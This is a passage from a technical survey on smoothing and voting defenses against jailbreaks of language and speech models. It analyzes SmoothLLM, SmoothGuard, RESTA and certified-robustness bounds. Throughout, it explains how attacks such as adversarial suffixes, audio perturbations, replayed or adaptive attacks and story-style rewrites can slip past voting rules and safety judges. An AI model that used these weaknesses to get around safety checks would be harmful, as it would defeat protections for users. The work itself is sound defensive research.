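The k-means algorithm then divides the ten embeddings into two clusters. It starts with two provisional centers, assigns each embedding to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. SmoothGuard keeps the larger cluster and returns the answer whose embedding is closest in direction to the cluster's center.

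Su and colleagues choose two clusters because they expect the attack to fail on most copies, leaving the answers from successful attacks in a smaller cluster. The algorithm produces two clusters even if the answers are not of two kinds. If all ten agree, it splits them by wording, which does little harm. If there are three kinds, it has to merge two of them or split one. The procedure also does not cover ties, where each cluster has five answers.

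SmoothGuard keeps a clean copy for ordinary requests. But in an attack, that copy contains the perturbation exactly as the attacker tuned it, so it almost always adds a vote for the attacker.

This procedure does not check for harm. If most answers explain how to rob a bank, SmoothGuard returns the most typical explanation. Grouping by meaning has the same weakness, but a designer is more likely to overlook it in SmoothGuard because Su and colleagues describe a more elaborate system in their overview. They call majority voting based on sentiment analysis a key component and mention feedback loops that refine the noise and clustering over time. Their pipeline diagram also includes "sentiment-aware" voting, but the equations and step-by-step description contain neither sentiment scores nor feedback. Their experiments use Llama Guard only to score the answers that SmoothGuard has already chosen.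 A sentiment score might separate an apologetic refusal from a cheerful reply, but it would not reliably separate harmful instructions from a harmless answer in the same tone.

### The same ten answers under different rules

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Someone asks how to rob a bank, and the recording contains a perturbation. The assistant makes nine noisy copies and keeps one clean copy, and the model gives these ten answers:

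- Three are refusals that contain "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". One of them is the answer to the first copy.
- Three ask the person to repeat the question, with no apology.
- Four are robbery instructions. Two describe a note passed to a cashier and two describe a break-in at night. One of the four comes from the clean copy.

SmoothLLM and the grouping method would normally add noise to all ten copies, but using the same answers throughout makes the rules easier to compare.

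| Rule | How the answers divide | What the person hears |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict vote, judge recognizes harm | 6 harmless, 4 harmful | A refusal or a request to repeat, with equal chances |
| Verdict vote, keyword judge | 7 "harmful", 3 harmless | Instructions (4 chances in 7) or a request to repeat (3 in 7) |
| Grouping, all instructions count as equivalent | 4, 3 and 3 | Instructions |
| Grouping, the two plans count as different | 3, 3, 2 and 2 | A refusal, because its group came first |
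| Clustering, refusals lie near requests to repeat | 6 and 4 | A refusal or a request to repeat |
| Clustering, refusals lie near instructions | 7 and 3 | Probably instructions |

The verdict vote with a good judge is the only rule in the table that protects the user however the harmless answers are worded. It counts refusals and requests to repeat together, since neither is harmful. The keyword judge wrongly groups requests to repeat with answers that give instructions. In that case, an assistant that refused whenever V was 1 would respond safely, but it would also refuse ordinary requests.

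Grouping fails here because the six harmless answers out of ten form two groups of three, which leaves the four instructions as the largest group. If the second language model is strict enough to separate the two robbery plans, the instructions split as well and the refusals win the tie. The outcome therefore depends on how strictly the model judges whether answers are equivalent, which has nothing to do with safety.

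Clustering groups answers with similar embeddings. Refusals may be grouped with requests to repeat, since both are short replies that decline to answer, or with instructions, since both mention robbing a bank. As an example of the second case, if instructions lie at 0 on a line, refusals at 1 and requests to repeat at 5, the larger cluster contains the four instructions and the three refusals. Its center is at 3/7, or about 0.43, which is nearer to the instructions, so SmoothGuard returns one of them.

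Grouping does better than a harm judge on ordinary requests. Suppose someone asks when the bank opens, and noise garbles a word in some of the copies, so seven answers give nine o'clock and three give the opening hours of a park. A harm judge labels all ten harmless, so the random pick is wrong three times in ten. Grouping by meaning returns nine o'clock. Clustering probably does too, though it may struggle when the right and wrong answers differ by a single word, as in "The bank opens at nine" and "The bank opens at ten".

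A system could combine the two approaches by taking the verdict vote first and refusing if the harmful side won. Otherwise it would discard any harmful answers and group the rest by meaning. In the robbery example, this leaves three refusals and three requests to repeat, and either response is acceptable.

### Voting word by word on transcripts

The rules so far apply only to complete answers. Speech recognition also allows a vote on individual words, because all the transcripts cover the same stretch of speech. ROVER, the merging tool that Olivier and Raj used, starts with one transcript and aligns the others to it one at a time, to minimize the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words. It also uses the time at which each word occurs in the recording. The result is a row of slots, each holding the candidates for one position, including the option of no word. The most frequent candidate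 in each slot wins.

Suppose three noisy copies of a spoken request give these transcripts:

- please all my sister
- please call my mister
- police call my sister

If three noisy copies give three different transcripts, a vote on whole sentences has no winner. Aligning the transcripts and voting on the word at each position can still produce a sentence, such as "please call my sister", even if none of the copies gave it. Olivier and Raj used a tool called ROVER to do this, usually with 16 transcripts. ROVER can also weight words by the recognizer's confidence, but they found no benefit and counted each word equally.

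They also tried averaging the recognizer's internal scores across noisy copies before converting them to text, which avoids alignment. They worried that an attack can produce extremely high scores, so a few badly affected copies might outweigh the rest, whereas in a vote each copy counts once regardless of its scores.

ROVER would help little with free-form answers. The words of a refusal don't line up with those of a list of instructions, so combining the two slot by slot would produce nonsense. A voice assistant that transcribes speech before passing it to a language model could still vote on the transcript, and would then run the language model only once. That option is not available for models that take in sound directly.

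### Voting on each token as the model writes

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation) that keeps the answers aligned while the model writes them. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the request and everything it has written so far. RESTA has the copies vote on every token, so they all continue the same text.

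RESTA was designed for written prompts. It converts the prompt into embedding vectors, one for each token, and makes ten copies with random noise added to the vectors. It adds noise only to the user's part of the prompt, since the attacker cannot change the rest. The model then predicts the most likely next token for each copy. RESTA adds the most common prediction to the answer and, without noise, to all ten copies before the next round.

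The voting stops after 20 tokens, and the model finishes the answer in a single run, using the original prompt without noise and the opening chosen by the vote. Hase and colleagues argue that a model usually continues as it began, so an answer that opens with "Sorry, but I cannot" tends to remain a refusal. Peri and colleagues rely on the same tendency in their attack when they try to make the model open with agreement. But from the 21st token onward, the model processes the attacker's input without added noise, and the opening is the only remaining defense.

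RESTA works without a judge or a second language model, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors, which outside users of a commercial model usually do not have. Hase and colleagues tried several kinds of noise because they suspected that the direction of a vector carries much of a token's meaning. One kind changes the vector in every direction equally, another changes only its length, and a third shifts it only at right angles to its original direction.

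Token votes can split just as votes between groups can. If four copies produce "Sure", three produce "I" and three produce "Sorry", then "Sure" wins, even if the other six would all have led to refusals. Those six must then continue from "Sure". Their votes on the next few tokens may still turn the answer into a refusal, but that is harder after "Sure".

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA only on text. For speech, the noise could go into either the vectors that the projection passes to the language model or the waveform. These defend against different kinds of change, as noise on a spectrogram and noise on a waveform do for a classifier.

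### Returning the center of the closest half

A more general method works for any output, as long as the distance between two outputs can be measured. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns its center. A ball is the set of all outputs within a certain distance of its center. The method is meant to limit how far a small change to the input can move the output.

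Suppose the outputs are single numbers, and five noisy copies give 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20. The smallest ball that holds at least half of them, meaning three, runs from 1 to 3, so the method returns its center, 2. If an attacker changes the 20 to 200, the result is still 2, while the average would jump from 6.8 to 42.8.

Finding the exact ball can be very slow for more complicated outputs, so Kumar and Goldstein choose one of the existing outputs instead. For each output, they take the median of its distances to all the outputs, including the zero distance to itself, and return the output with the smallest median. In the example this is again 2, whose median distance is 1. The ball around the chosen output needs a radius at most twice that of the best ball, because any two points inside a ball are at most two radii apart.

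The method then draws a fresh batch of noisy copies to check that the ball holds about half of all possible outputs, and it abstains if it can't confirm this with enough confidence. Ten copies are too few, because at the confidence level Kumar and Goldstein use, their formula always leads to an abstention with fewer than 12. Estimating the ball's share of outputs to within five percentage points takes about 1,200 copies.

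Kumar and Goldstein mention language as a possible application, but their experiments range from sets to images. To apply the method to spoken requests, a designer would have to choose how to measure the distance between answers, for example with embeddings. Unlike SmoothGuard, center smoothing does not force the answers into two clusters. In the robbery example, no kind of answer makes up half of the ten, so the ball would have to include at least two kinds, and its large radius would show that the answers disagree. A small radius shows only that the answers agree. Ten nearly identical sets of robbery instructions would fit in a small ball, and an assistant without a judge would return one of them.

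## When does the vote add protection beyond noise or a judge alone?

A plain majority vote makes an attack less likely to succeed if it works on fewer than half of the noisy copies, and more likely to succeed if it works on more than half. The added protection therefore depends on how success rates vary across attacks, which an average success rate does not show.

### From one copy to eleven

Take one attacked recording, and let p be the chance that a noisy copy of it gets a harmful answer. Every copy has its own random noise, so the copies succeed or fail independently, like flips of a biased coin. SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer whenever most copies produce one. For an odd number of copies N, the chance of that is

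F(p) = Σ C(N, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over j from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N. Each term is the chance that exactly j copies give harmful answers. With eleven copies, the sum runs from six to eleven.

| Chance that one copy fails (p) | Vote over 3 fails | Vote over 11 fails | Vote over 101 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
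| 30% | 22% | 7.8% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 75% | 84% | 97% | over 99.99% |

If every attack succeeds on 30 percent of its copies, a majority vote over eleven copies cuts the attack success rate from 30 to about 8 percent. With two copies, an attack has to succeed on both, because SmoothLLM counts ties as harmless. It therefore gets through 9 percent of the time, less often than with three copies.

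An attacker can also replay the same recording, and the assistant will draw fresh noise each time. At 7.8 percent per try, the attack has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. With a single noisy copy and no vote, that chance would be 97 percent.

### Why the average misleads

Now suppose that 60 percent of attacks never survive the noise, and the other 40 percent survive on three copies in four. One noisy copy still fails to stop 30 percent of attacks on average. But a vote over eleven copies fails to stop 97 percent of the attacks in the second group, or about 39 percent of all attacks. The vote does worse than a single noisy copy, and adding copies pushes its failure rate toward 40 percent.

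The binomial formula is correct for each attack separately, but replacing p with an average over attacks is a mistake. Voting makes the more likely outcome on each request even more likely, so the overall failure rate depends on how p varies between attacks. With eleven copies and an average p of 30 percent, the vote can fail on anywhere from about 8 to about 40 percent of attacks. The two examples lie almost at the ends of that range.

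In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in ordinary question answering. They asked GPT-3.5 each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. For one claim, a single call was right 67 percent of the time, so adding calls made the right answer more likely to win the vote. For another, a single call gave the right answer 34 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 56 percent of the time, so adding calls made that wrong answer more likely to win.

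They also derive the best number of calls for a mixture of two kinds of question, and the formula carries over to attacks. Suppose 60 percent of attacks succeed on 15 percent of copies and 40 percent succeed on 60 percent of copies. The vote then fails on 33 percent of attacks with one copy, 29 percent with five, 30 percent with eleven and 39 percent with 101. The formula of Chen and colleagues puts the best number at 5.2, which agrees. (Their theorem about the shape of the curve has its conditions the wrong way round and would predict steady improvement in this case.)

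A single value of p is unlikely to fit all real attacks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts to jailbreak several commercial and open models with 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all prompts, the success rate improved much more slowly on most models, because some prompts had a tiny chance of success per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the average can follow this slower curve only if such prompts are common enough. Their data cover repeated attempts at a prompt, so they don't measure how many audio perturbations would survive on most noisy copies.

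A test that runs each attacked recording once with noise, like the single-copy defense of Peri and colleagues, cannot distinguish the two populations in the example, because both would show 30 percent.

### What a stricter threshold costs

An assistant could refuse a request when only a few copies, rather than a majority, lead to refusals. This catches attacks that survive the noise more often, but it also blocks more ordinary requests. The table below compares a harmless request with two attacks, using eleven copies of each and counting each refusal as a vote to refuse. The model refuses the harmless request on 10 percent of copies, perhaps because the noise makes a word sound suspicious. One attack succeeds on 30 percent of copies and the other on 75 percent, and the model refuses on the rest.

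| Refusals needed, out of 11 | Harmless request refused | 30% attack gets through | 75% attack gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | under 0.001% | 4% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.005% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.06% | 46% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.4% | 71% |
| 6 (majority) | 0.03% | 8% | 97% |

The majority rule almost never refuses the harmless request, while a rule that refuses if any copy is refused blocks it 69 percent of the time. Requiring three refusals does better in all three columns than a single noisy copy, which would give 10, 30 and 75 percent. The model refuses the harmless request on 10 percent of copies and the harder attack on 25 percent, so requiring three refusals in eleven is a workable compromise. With more copies, a threshold between those two rates would separate the requests more cleanly. If the model refused both equally often, no threshold could separate them.

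The average refusal rate can also be misleading here. A 10 percent rate could mean that the model refuses one in ten harmless requests on every copy and never refuses the other nine. All five rules would then wrongly refuse 10 percent of harmless requests.

Erase-and-Check, a defense for written prompts, uses the strictest rule. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that act on the prompt, it erases stretches of the prompt, runs a safety filter on each remainder, and declares the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends a short enough string to a harmful request, one remainder is the request alone, so the method catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests without the string. That rate is 92 percent for one of the two filters tested and 99 percent for the other. Adding noise to speech provides no such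 guarantee, because every noisy copy still contains the perturbation.

### The assumption behind SmoothLLM's certificate

Robey and colleagues used the vote arithmetic to derive a certificate for written prompts. In the attack they consider, a harmful request is followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of odd characters that makes the attack work. They call the suffix k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters are changed.

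Suppose the defense replaces M characters chosen at random from the whole prompt. Under this assumption, a copy is safe if at least k of the replaced characters fall in the suffix and actually change. The chance of this, α, depends only on the lengths of the prompt and suffix, the number of replacements, the size of the alphabet and k. The certified defense success probability is the chance that at least half the copies are safe:

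DSP = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N

The proof needs only counting and coin flips. The formula for the number of ways to choose positions in the suffix has a misprint, with M instead of the suffix length, but this does not affect the idea.

The weak point is k-instability. Read literally, the definition requires every string that differs from the suffix in k or more places to fail as an attack. If an attacker can find two working suffixes of the same length for one request, neither is k-unstable for any k up to the number of places where they differ.

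Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption in a milder form, by measuring how attack success falls as more characters change. They took 500 harmful prompts and attacked two open models, Llama2 and Vicuna, in their 7-billion-parameter versions. One attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for a suffix. The other, PAIR, has a language model reword the request until it works. For GCG on Llama2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

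attack success after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which falls steeply and then levels off at 1.3 percent. They read this as strong evidence against k-instability. It certainly rules out one k for all attacks, though if each suffix broke at its own k, the average would also decline gradually. Some of the remaining 1.3 percent may be judging errors, as they note that this floor depends partly on how the jailbreak detector reacts to a model's answers.

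Their replacement is the (k, ε)-unstable suffix. When at least k of its characters have changed, a random copy may still jailbreak the model, but with probability at most ε. The chance that a copy is safe is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes fall in the suffix)

and the vote formula stays the same. With ε = 0, this is essentially the original certificate.

### Does the case study need ten copies?

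Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider an organization that wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama2 with 95 percent probability. It accepts ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve drops below that level at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense changes 24 characters. They conclude that ten copies are usually enough.

On average, 10 of the 24 changes fall in the suffix, and the chance of at least six is 97.8 percent. Multiplying by 0.95 gives α = 92.9 percent, so a single copy almost meets the target. Two copies raise the certified figure to 99.5 percent because a tie counts as a success. Three copies give 98.6 percent, and ten give about 99.998 percent, far above the organization's target.

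Even the second copy is barely necessary. The 92.9 percent figure comes from assuming that every copy with fewer than six changes fails to stop the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a tighter estimate of 94.96 percent for a single copy, which uses the fitted curve for those copies. Using the curve for all copies gives 97.7 percent. By their own measurements, one randomly altered copy would therefore meet the target without a vote.

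A more serious problem is that ε is defined for a single suffix, but the case study takes its value from an average over many attacks. The certificate then treats every suffix as equally fragile. Suppose the 7.1 percent of copies that may fail all come from 7.1 percent of suffixes that survive every change. The vote would fail on those suffixes however many copies it used, and the defense would never reach 95 percent. The average therefore doesn't show whether one or two copies would be enough for the organization to reach its target or whether no number would.

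The fitted curve also gives a success rate of about 31 percent when extended back to zero changes. This suggests that most of the prompts in the average had not jailbroken Llama2 before any changes. If so, the 4.4 percent success rate at six changes would be about 14 percent among the attacks that originally worked, assuming that none of the others began to work after the changes.

### A forecast for familiar attacks

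The certificate of Cohen and colleagues relies only on the votes for the recording at hand, so it also covers attacks that nobody has found yet. The (k, ε) certificate instead relies mainly on a number measured on past attacks. There is no way to tell whether a new prompt contains a suffix or how fragile that suffix is, so the certificate has to assume that any suffix resembles those in the test set.

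In the tests, the success rate of PAIR attacks generally fell more slowly than that of GCG attacks and leveled off higher, because changing a few letters rarely destroys the meaning of a persuasive request. An ε measured on GCG would therefore overstate the protection against PAIR. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that their fitted values hold only for one pairing of model and attack, and that a real deployment would need new measurements. They also exclude attackers who adjust the suffix in response to the random copies.

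*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) distinguishes replayed attacks, which were built against an undefended model, from adaptive ones. An ε from replayed attacks doesn't apply to adaptive attacks, because those favor suffixes with a high ε. The certificate is best understood as a forecast that holds as long as attackers use the methods already tested.

### What an audio version would have to measure

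Counting characters has no equivalent in audio. Random replacements may or may not change the suffix of a written attack, whereas Gaussian noise changes every sample of a recording and has nearly the same total size in every copy. An audio version would therefore replace k with the noise level σ and measure p directly for each attacked recording.

Estimating p for a recording takes many noisy copies. With 100 copies, the standard error is about 5 percentage points when p is near one half, which is small enough to clearly distinguish a recording at 30 percent from one at 50 percent, but not one at 48 percent. Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a probability smaller than one divided by the number of samples can't be resolved for a single prompt, and they estimate how common such cases are by fitting a distribution across prompts.

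The result should be reported as a distribution of p across recordings. For a majority vote, the most useful figure is the share of attacked recordings with p above one half, because adding copies makes the vote more likely to fail on those. If 59 randomly chosen recordings all had p below one half, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of attacked recordings from the same source have p above one half. With 100 copies per recording, this test takes 5,900 model runs for one attack at one noise level, and somewhat more if some recordings have p close to one half.

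A developer would need separate measurements for louder perturbations, for each model and judge, and for attacks designed to survive noise. To set the threshold, the developer would also need to run the same procedure on harmless recordings and measure the distribution of refusal rates. The results would still describe only the attacks in the sample.

### Why not let the judge check one answer?

If a judge can recognize harmful answers, the assistant could run the model once on the original recording and block the answer if the judge flags it. This takes one run instead of eleven, and ordinary requests keep their full sound quality. With a perfect judge, no harmful answer would reach the user.

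The objection also applies to how researchers score these defenses. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) used human judges to decide whether attacks had obtained bomb-making help, because if an automated grader had decided, using that same grader as a filter would have been a perfect defense by construction. Robey and colleagues use one function, JB, both to count votes and to define a successful jailbreak. By that measure, blocking every answer that JB flags would reduce attack success to zero with a single run, while SmoothLLM does worse because it can return flagged answers.

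Real judges make mistakes, however. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) presents a new jailbreak attack that uses written prompts. When Llama Guard checked the model's answers, the attack's success rate fell from 86 to 28 percent, so the filter missed about a third of the successful attacks. Another filter, which multiplies two scores, one of them for how far the model engages with the request, reduced the success rate of every attack tested to between 1 and 4 percent. Both filters checked only the final prompts and answers, so an attacker who optimized against them might do better.

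Suppose a judge misses one harmful answer in three, at random, and never flags a harmless one. Suppose also that the attack always works on the original recording. The assistant refuses if the judge flags enough answers, and otherwise returns a random unflagged answer.

| What the assistant does | Harmful answer, if the attack works on 30% of noisy copies | Harmful answer, if it works on every copy |
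|---|---|---|
| Judges one answer to the original recording | 33% | 33% |
| Judges one answer to a noisy copy | 10% | 33% |
| Judges 11 noisy copies, refuses if most are flagged | 12% | 12% |
| Judges 11 noisy copies, refuses if any is flagged | 1% | under 0.001% |

For the weaker attack, most of the improvement comes from the noise. The majority vote is slightly worse than a single noisy copy with the same judge, because one flagged answer no longer leads to a refusal. The assistant picks another answer instead, and the judge may have missed a problem with that one. The vote helps when the attack survives the noise, because the judge has eleven chances to detect it. But the assistant could get much the same benefit by sampling eleven answers to the original recording, provided the answers vary.

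These gains disappear if the judge's errors depend on the request, because the eleven verdicts then share the same errors. Suppose a judge missed every harmful answer on one third of topics and caught every one on the rest. In the first column, judging one noisy copy and both votes over eleven would all give 10 percent. In the second column, every rule would give 33 percent.

The strict rule also multiplies false alarms. If any one of eleven flags is enough to block a request, a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers would block more than 10 percent of ordinary requests. That exceeds the limit in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, which counts a defense as compromised if stopping the attacks would require refusing more than 5 percent of ordinary requests. A crude judge makes the problem much worse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a language model answered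 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. A keyword judge found at least one jailbreak for every request, while manual inspection found one for about 42 percent of them.

The same experiment suggests a case where a majority vote would work well. Unaltered requests rarely got a harmful answer on a single try, but 100 tries often produced at least one. When a model refuses almost every time, a majority of eleven answers will almost never be harmful, even if the judge is mediocre.

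Grouping by meaning corrected the garbled opening hours in the earlier example. If the perturbation fails on most copies, grouping can also undo an attack that a harm judge would not flag, such as one that sends a message to the wrong person. Grouping can also help when someone plays a perturbation through a loudspeaker while another person asks an innocent question. A judge can block the harmful answer, but the person still gets no reply. If the perturbation works on 30 percent of noisy copies and the rest give the right answer, a single noisy copy is right 70 percent of the time, and a vote over eleven copies is right 92 percent of the time.

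## How much of the guarantee survives for generated text?

For generated text, the theorem about labels guarantees the verdict on the answer but not its wording. Seferis and colleagues treat the language model and the judge as a single classifier that takes a noisy copy and outputs "harmful" or "harmless". The theorem applies to any classifier, so if more than half of all possible noisy copies would get a harmless verdict, and q is their exact share, the majority verdict stays harmless for every perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

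A user who hears that an assistant is "certified" could take it to mean any of four things:

- The majority verdict over all possible noisy copies stays the same.
- The verdict of the ten or so copies that the assistant actually draws stays the same.
- The person hears the same answer.
- The person never hears anything harmful.

The theorem proves only that the majority over all possible copies stays the same. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may mistake such certificates for complete safety guarantees.

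### When the judge makes mistakes

Let p be the share of noisy copies whose answers really are harmless. Seferis and colleagues suppose that the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability ε. Harmless verdicts then come from harmless answers that the judge gets right and harmful answers that it gets wrong:

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

Solving for p gives their correction:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

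If 80 percent of the verdicts are harmless and the judge errs 10 percent of the time, p is 87.5 percent. The corrected share is higher because errors of this kind make any majority look smaller. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a developer who knows only that the error rate ε is below one half can ignore it, since p is then at least as large as q.

Using q unchanged is also safer than putting a guess for ε into the formula. A developer usually knows only an upper limit on ε, and a larger ε gives a larger p. If the judge in the example errs 2 percent of the time, p is 81 percent, and a developer who assumed an error rate of 10 percent would certify too large a radius.

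All of this assumes that the judge misses harmful answers exactly as often as it flags harmless ones. Suppose instead that it misses 30 percent of harmful answers and makes no other mistakes. If 43 percent of the answers are harmless, the judge passes all of them and 30 percent of the harmful ones, so it reports 60 percent harmless. The procedure then certifies a harmless majority out to 0.25σ, although most of the answers are harmful. The judge's overall error rate is only 17 percent, well below the limit of one half. Using 17 percent in the correction raises the estimate from 60 to 65 percent, even further from the true 43 percent.

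Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978 that keeps the two kinds of error apart. They apply it to judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. With m for the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and a for the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, it becomes

p = (q − m) / (1 − m − a)

When m and a are equal, this formula reduces to the one from Seferis and colleagues. With m = 0.3, a = 0 and q = 0.6, the general formula gives the true value of 43 percent.

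A developer can get a safe lower bound without knowing a, because false alarms only make the reported share too low. If the judge misses at most a share M of harmful answers, then

p ≥ (q − M) / (1 − M)

Under this bound, a judge that misses harmful answers reduces the certified radius only slightly when the votes are close to unanimous. With 10,000 harmless verdicts out of 10,000, the plain certificate has a radius of 3.2σ. If the judge might miss half of all harmful answers, the radius shrinks only to 3.0σ, because such a judge would almost certainly have flagged a few if there had been many.

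But M has to hold for the answers to this particular request. If the judge misses every harmful answer on one topic, M is 1 for that topic, and the developer would learn nothing about harm from 10,000 verdicts of "harmless".

### Measured error rates

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four open judges called harmful answers harmless and harmless answers harmful, using 50 answers of each kind. A language model then rewrote the answers as stories. A human annotator gave the rewritten answers the same labels as before, but the judges' error rates changed. For each style, the table adds a column with the calculated share of answers that a judge would call harmless if exactly half were harmful.

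| Judge | Original: missed / wrongly flagged | Harmless verdicts at an even split | Stories: missed / wrongly flagged | Harmless verdicts at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 45% | 36% / 14% | 61% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 70% | 70% / 4% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 46% | 2% / 18% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 45% | 12% / 6% | 53% |

If the calculated figure is above 50 percent, the judge can find a harmless majority where none exists. On stories, this is true of three of the four judges. ShieldGemma would label 70 percent of answers harmless even if all of them were harmful, which is enough for a radius of 0.52σ. Each rate is based on only 50 answers, so some of these figures could be off by more than ten points, but the two kinds of error are clearly unequal for most of the judges.

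Answers obtained by an attack may be even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58 percent on another's. A judge with 50 percent accuracy on such a set passes the same share of harmful answers as harmless ones, so m and a add up to 1 and the correction divides by zero.

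These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and reports that they found 5,205 of the 6,642 harmless. This sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. Still, borderline answers decide close votes. Adding more judges may not help, since on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label.

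A developer could measure m on human-labeled answers, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that a calibration may not hold equally well across models. The correction that Lee and colleagues use can handle a change in the proportion of harmful answers, but not a change in m, which a new style of answer can cause.

### Certifying a vision-language model

Seferis and colleagues tried their method on LLaVA 1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters that takes an image and a written prompt. They used 40 harmful prompts from an earlier attack that used a specially altered image to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They kept each prompt fixed, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, and ran the model on up to 10,000 noisy copies at 99.9 percent confidence. They used Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to judge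 each answer without the request.

For an image and a prompt that the model mostly refuses to help with, the certificates prove that no small change to the image can make harmful verdicts the majority. On most prompts, nearly all noisy copies got harmless verdicts. The verdicts were even closer to unanimous for Llama 3.2, a second model, and Seferis and colleagues attribute this to its stronger safety training.

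Some requests can't get a certificate. On prompt 7, LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to noisy copies, so there was no harmless majority to certify. More copies would only have confirmed this. The method can only preserve a refusal that the model already gives reliably under noise.

On average, 100 copies gave about half the certified radius of 10,000 copies and about 60 percent of the radius of 1,000. Unanimous votes would give almost the same ratios (47 and 61 percent) on any model, so the ratios depend mostly on the number of votes counted. Losing half the radius matters when the radius is already small, though the paper's abstract describes the loss from using far fewer copies as minimal.

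The experiment is limited as evidence about safety because it reports certified radii, not how often attacks succeed against the smoothed system. It also treats Gemma's verdicts as correct. Seferis and colleagues expect a strong language model to recognize harm with near-perfect accuracy, but they give no measured error rate for Gemma.

### A vote over eleven copies can still fail

The certificate concerns the majority over all possible noisy copies, while a deployed assistant draws only a few. Suppose 99 percent of the noisy copies of a clean recording would get a harmless verdict. The certified radius is 2.33σ. An attacker adds a perturbation of size 2σ, which is inside the radius. By the formula for the worst-case vote share, the harmless side could fall to

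Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 2) = Φ(0.33) ≈ 63 percent

If each copy has a 37 percent chance of getting a harmful verdict, the correct verdict has a 63 percent chance, which is still a majority, as the certificate guarantees. But with eleven copies, six or more will get a harmful verdict about 19 percent of the time. The assistant then reaches the wrong verdict even though the certificate is correct.

| Size of perturbation | Lowest possible harmless share | Vote over 11 fails | Vote over 101 fails |
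|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1σ | 91% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 1.5σ | 80% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |
| 2σ | 63% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 2.3σ | 51% | 47% | 42% |

Near the edge of the radius, even 101 copies offer little protection in the worst case.

A developer can certify the finite vote by demanding more than a bare majority. An eleven-copy vote fails at most 1 percent of the time if the harmless share stays above about 81 percent. The radius within which the theorem guarantees that share is

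σ · (Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.81)) ≈ 1.5σ

which is about a third smaller than the original 2.33σ. This version covers the decision that the assistant actually makes, provided that the 99 percent is itself a lower bound from a large enough sample.

The assistant could instead abstain when the vote is close, as PREDICT does. At 99.9 percent confidence, PREDICT accepts a vote over eleven copies only if they all agree. If each copy has a 63 percent chance of being judged harmless, all eleven are judged harmless about 0.6 percent of the time, so the assistant would almost always abstain.

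SmoothLLM's certificate for written prompts does account for the number of copies, but it relies on the k-instability assumption, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra dispute.

### Random wording and the extra clean copy

Language models often choose their words partly at random, and Seferis and colleagues left this randomness on. The theorem still holds. Whether the model answers a given noisy copy harmlessly is now a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a definite yes or no, and the worst-case proof by Delattre and colleagues allows any function with values in that range. The share p then averages over both the noise in the recording and the model's random choices.

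For this to work, each copy needs its own random choices. If all the copies share one random seed (the number that determines those choices), their votes reflect the model's behavior only under that seed, so the certificate would not cover a later run with another. Changing the model's settings or written instructions also changes the classifier, so the developer would have to certify it again.

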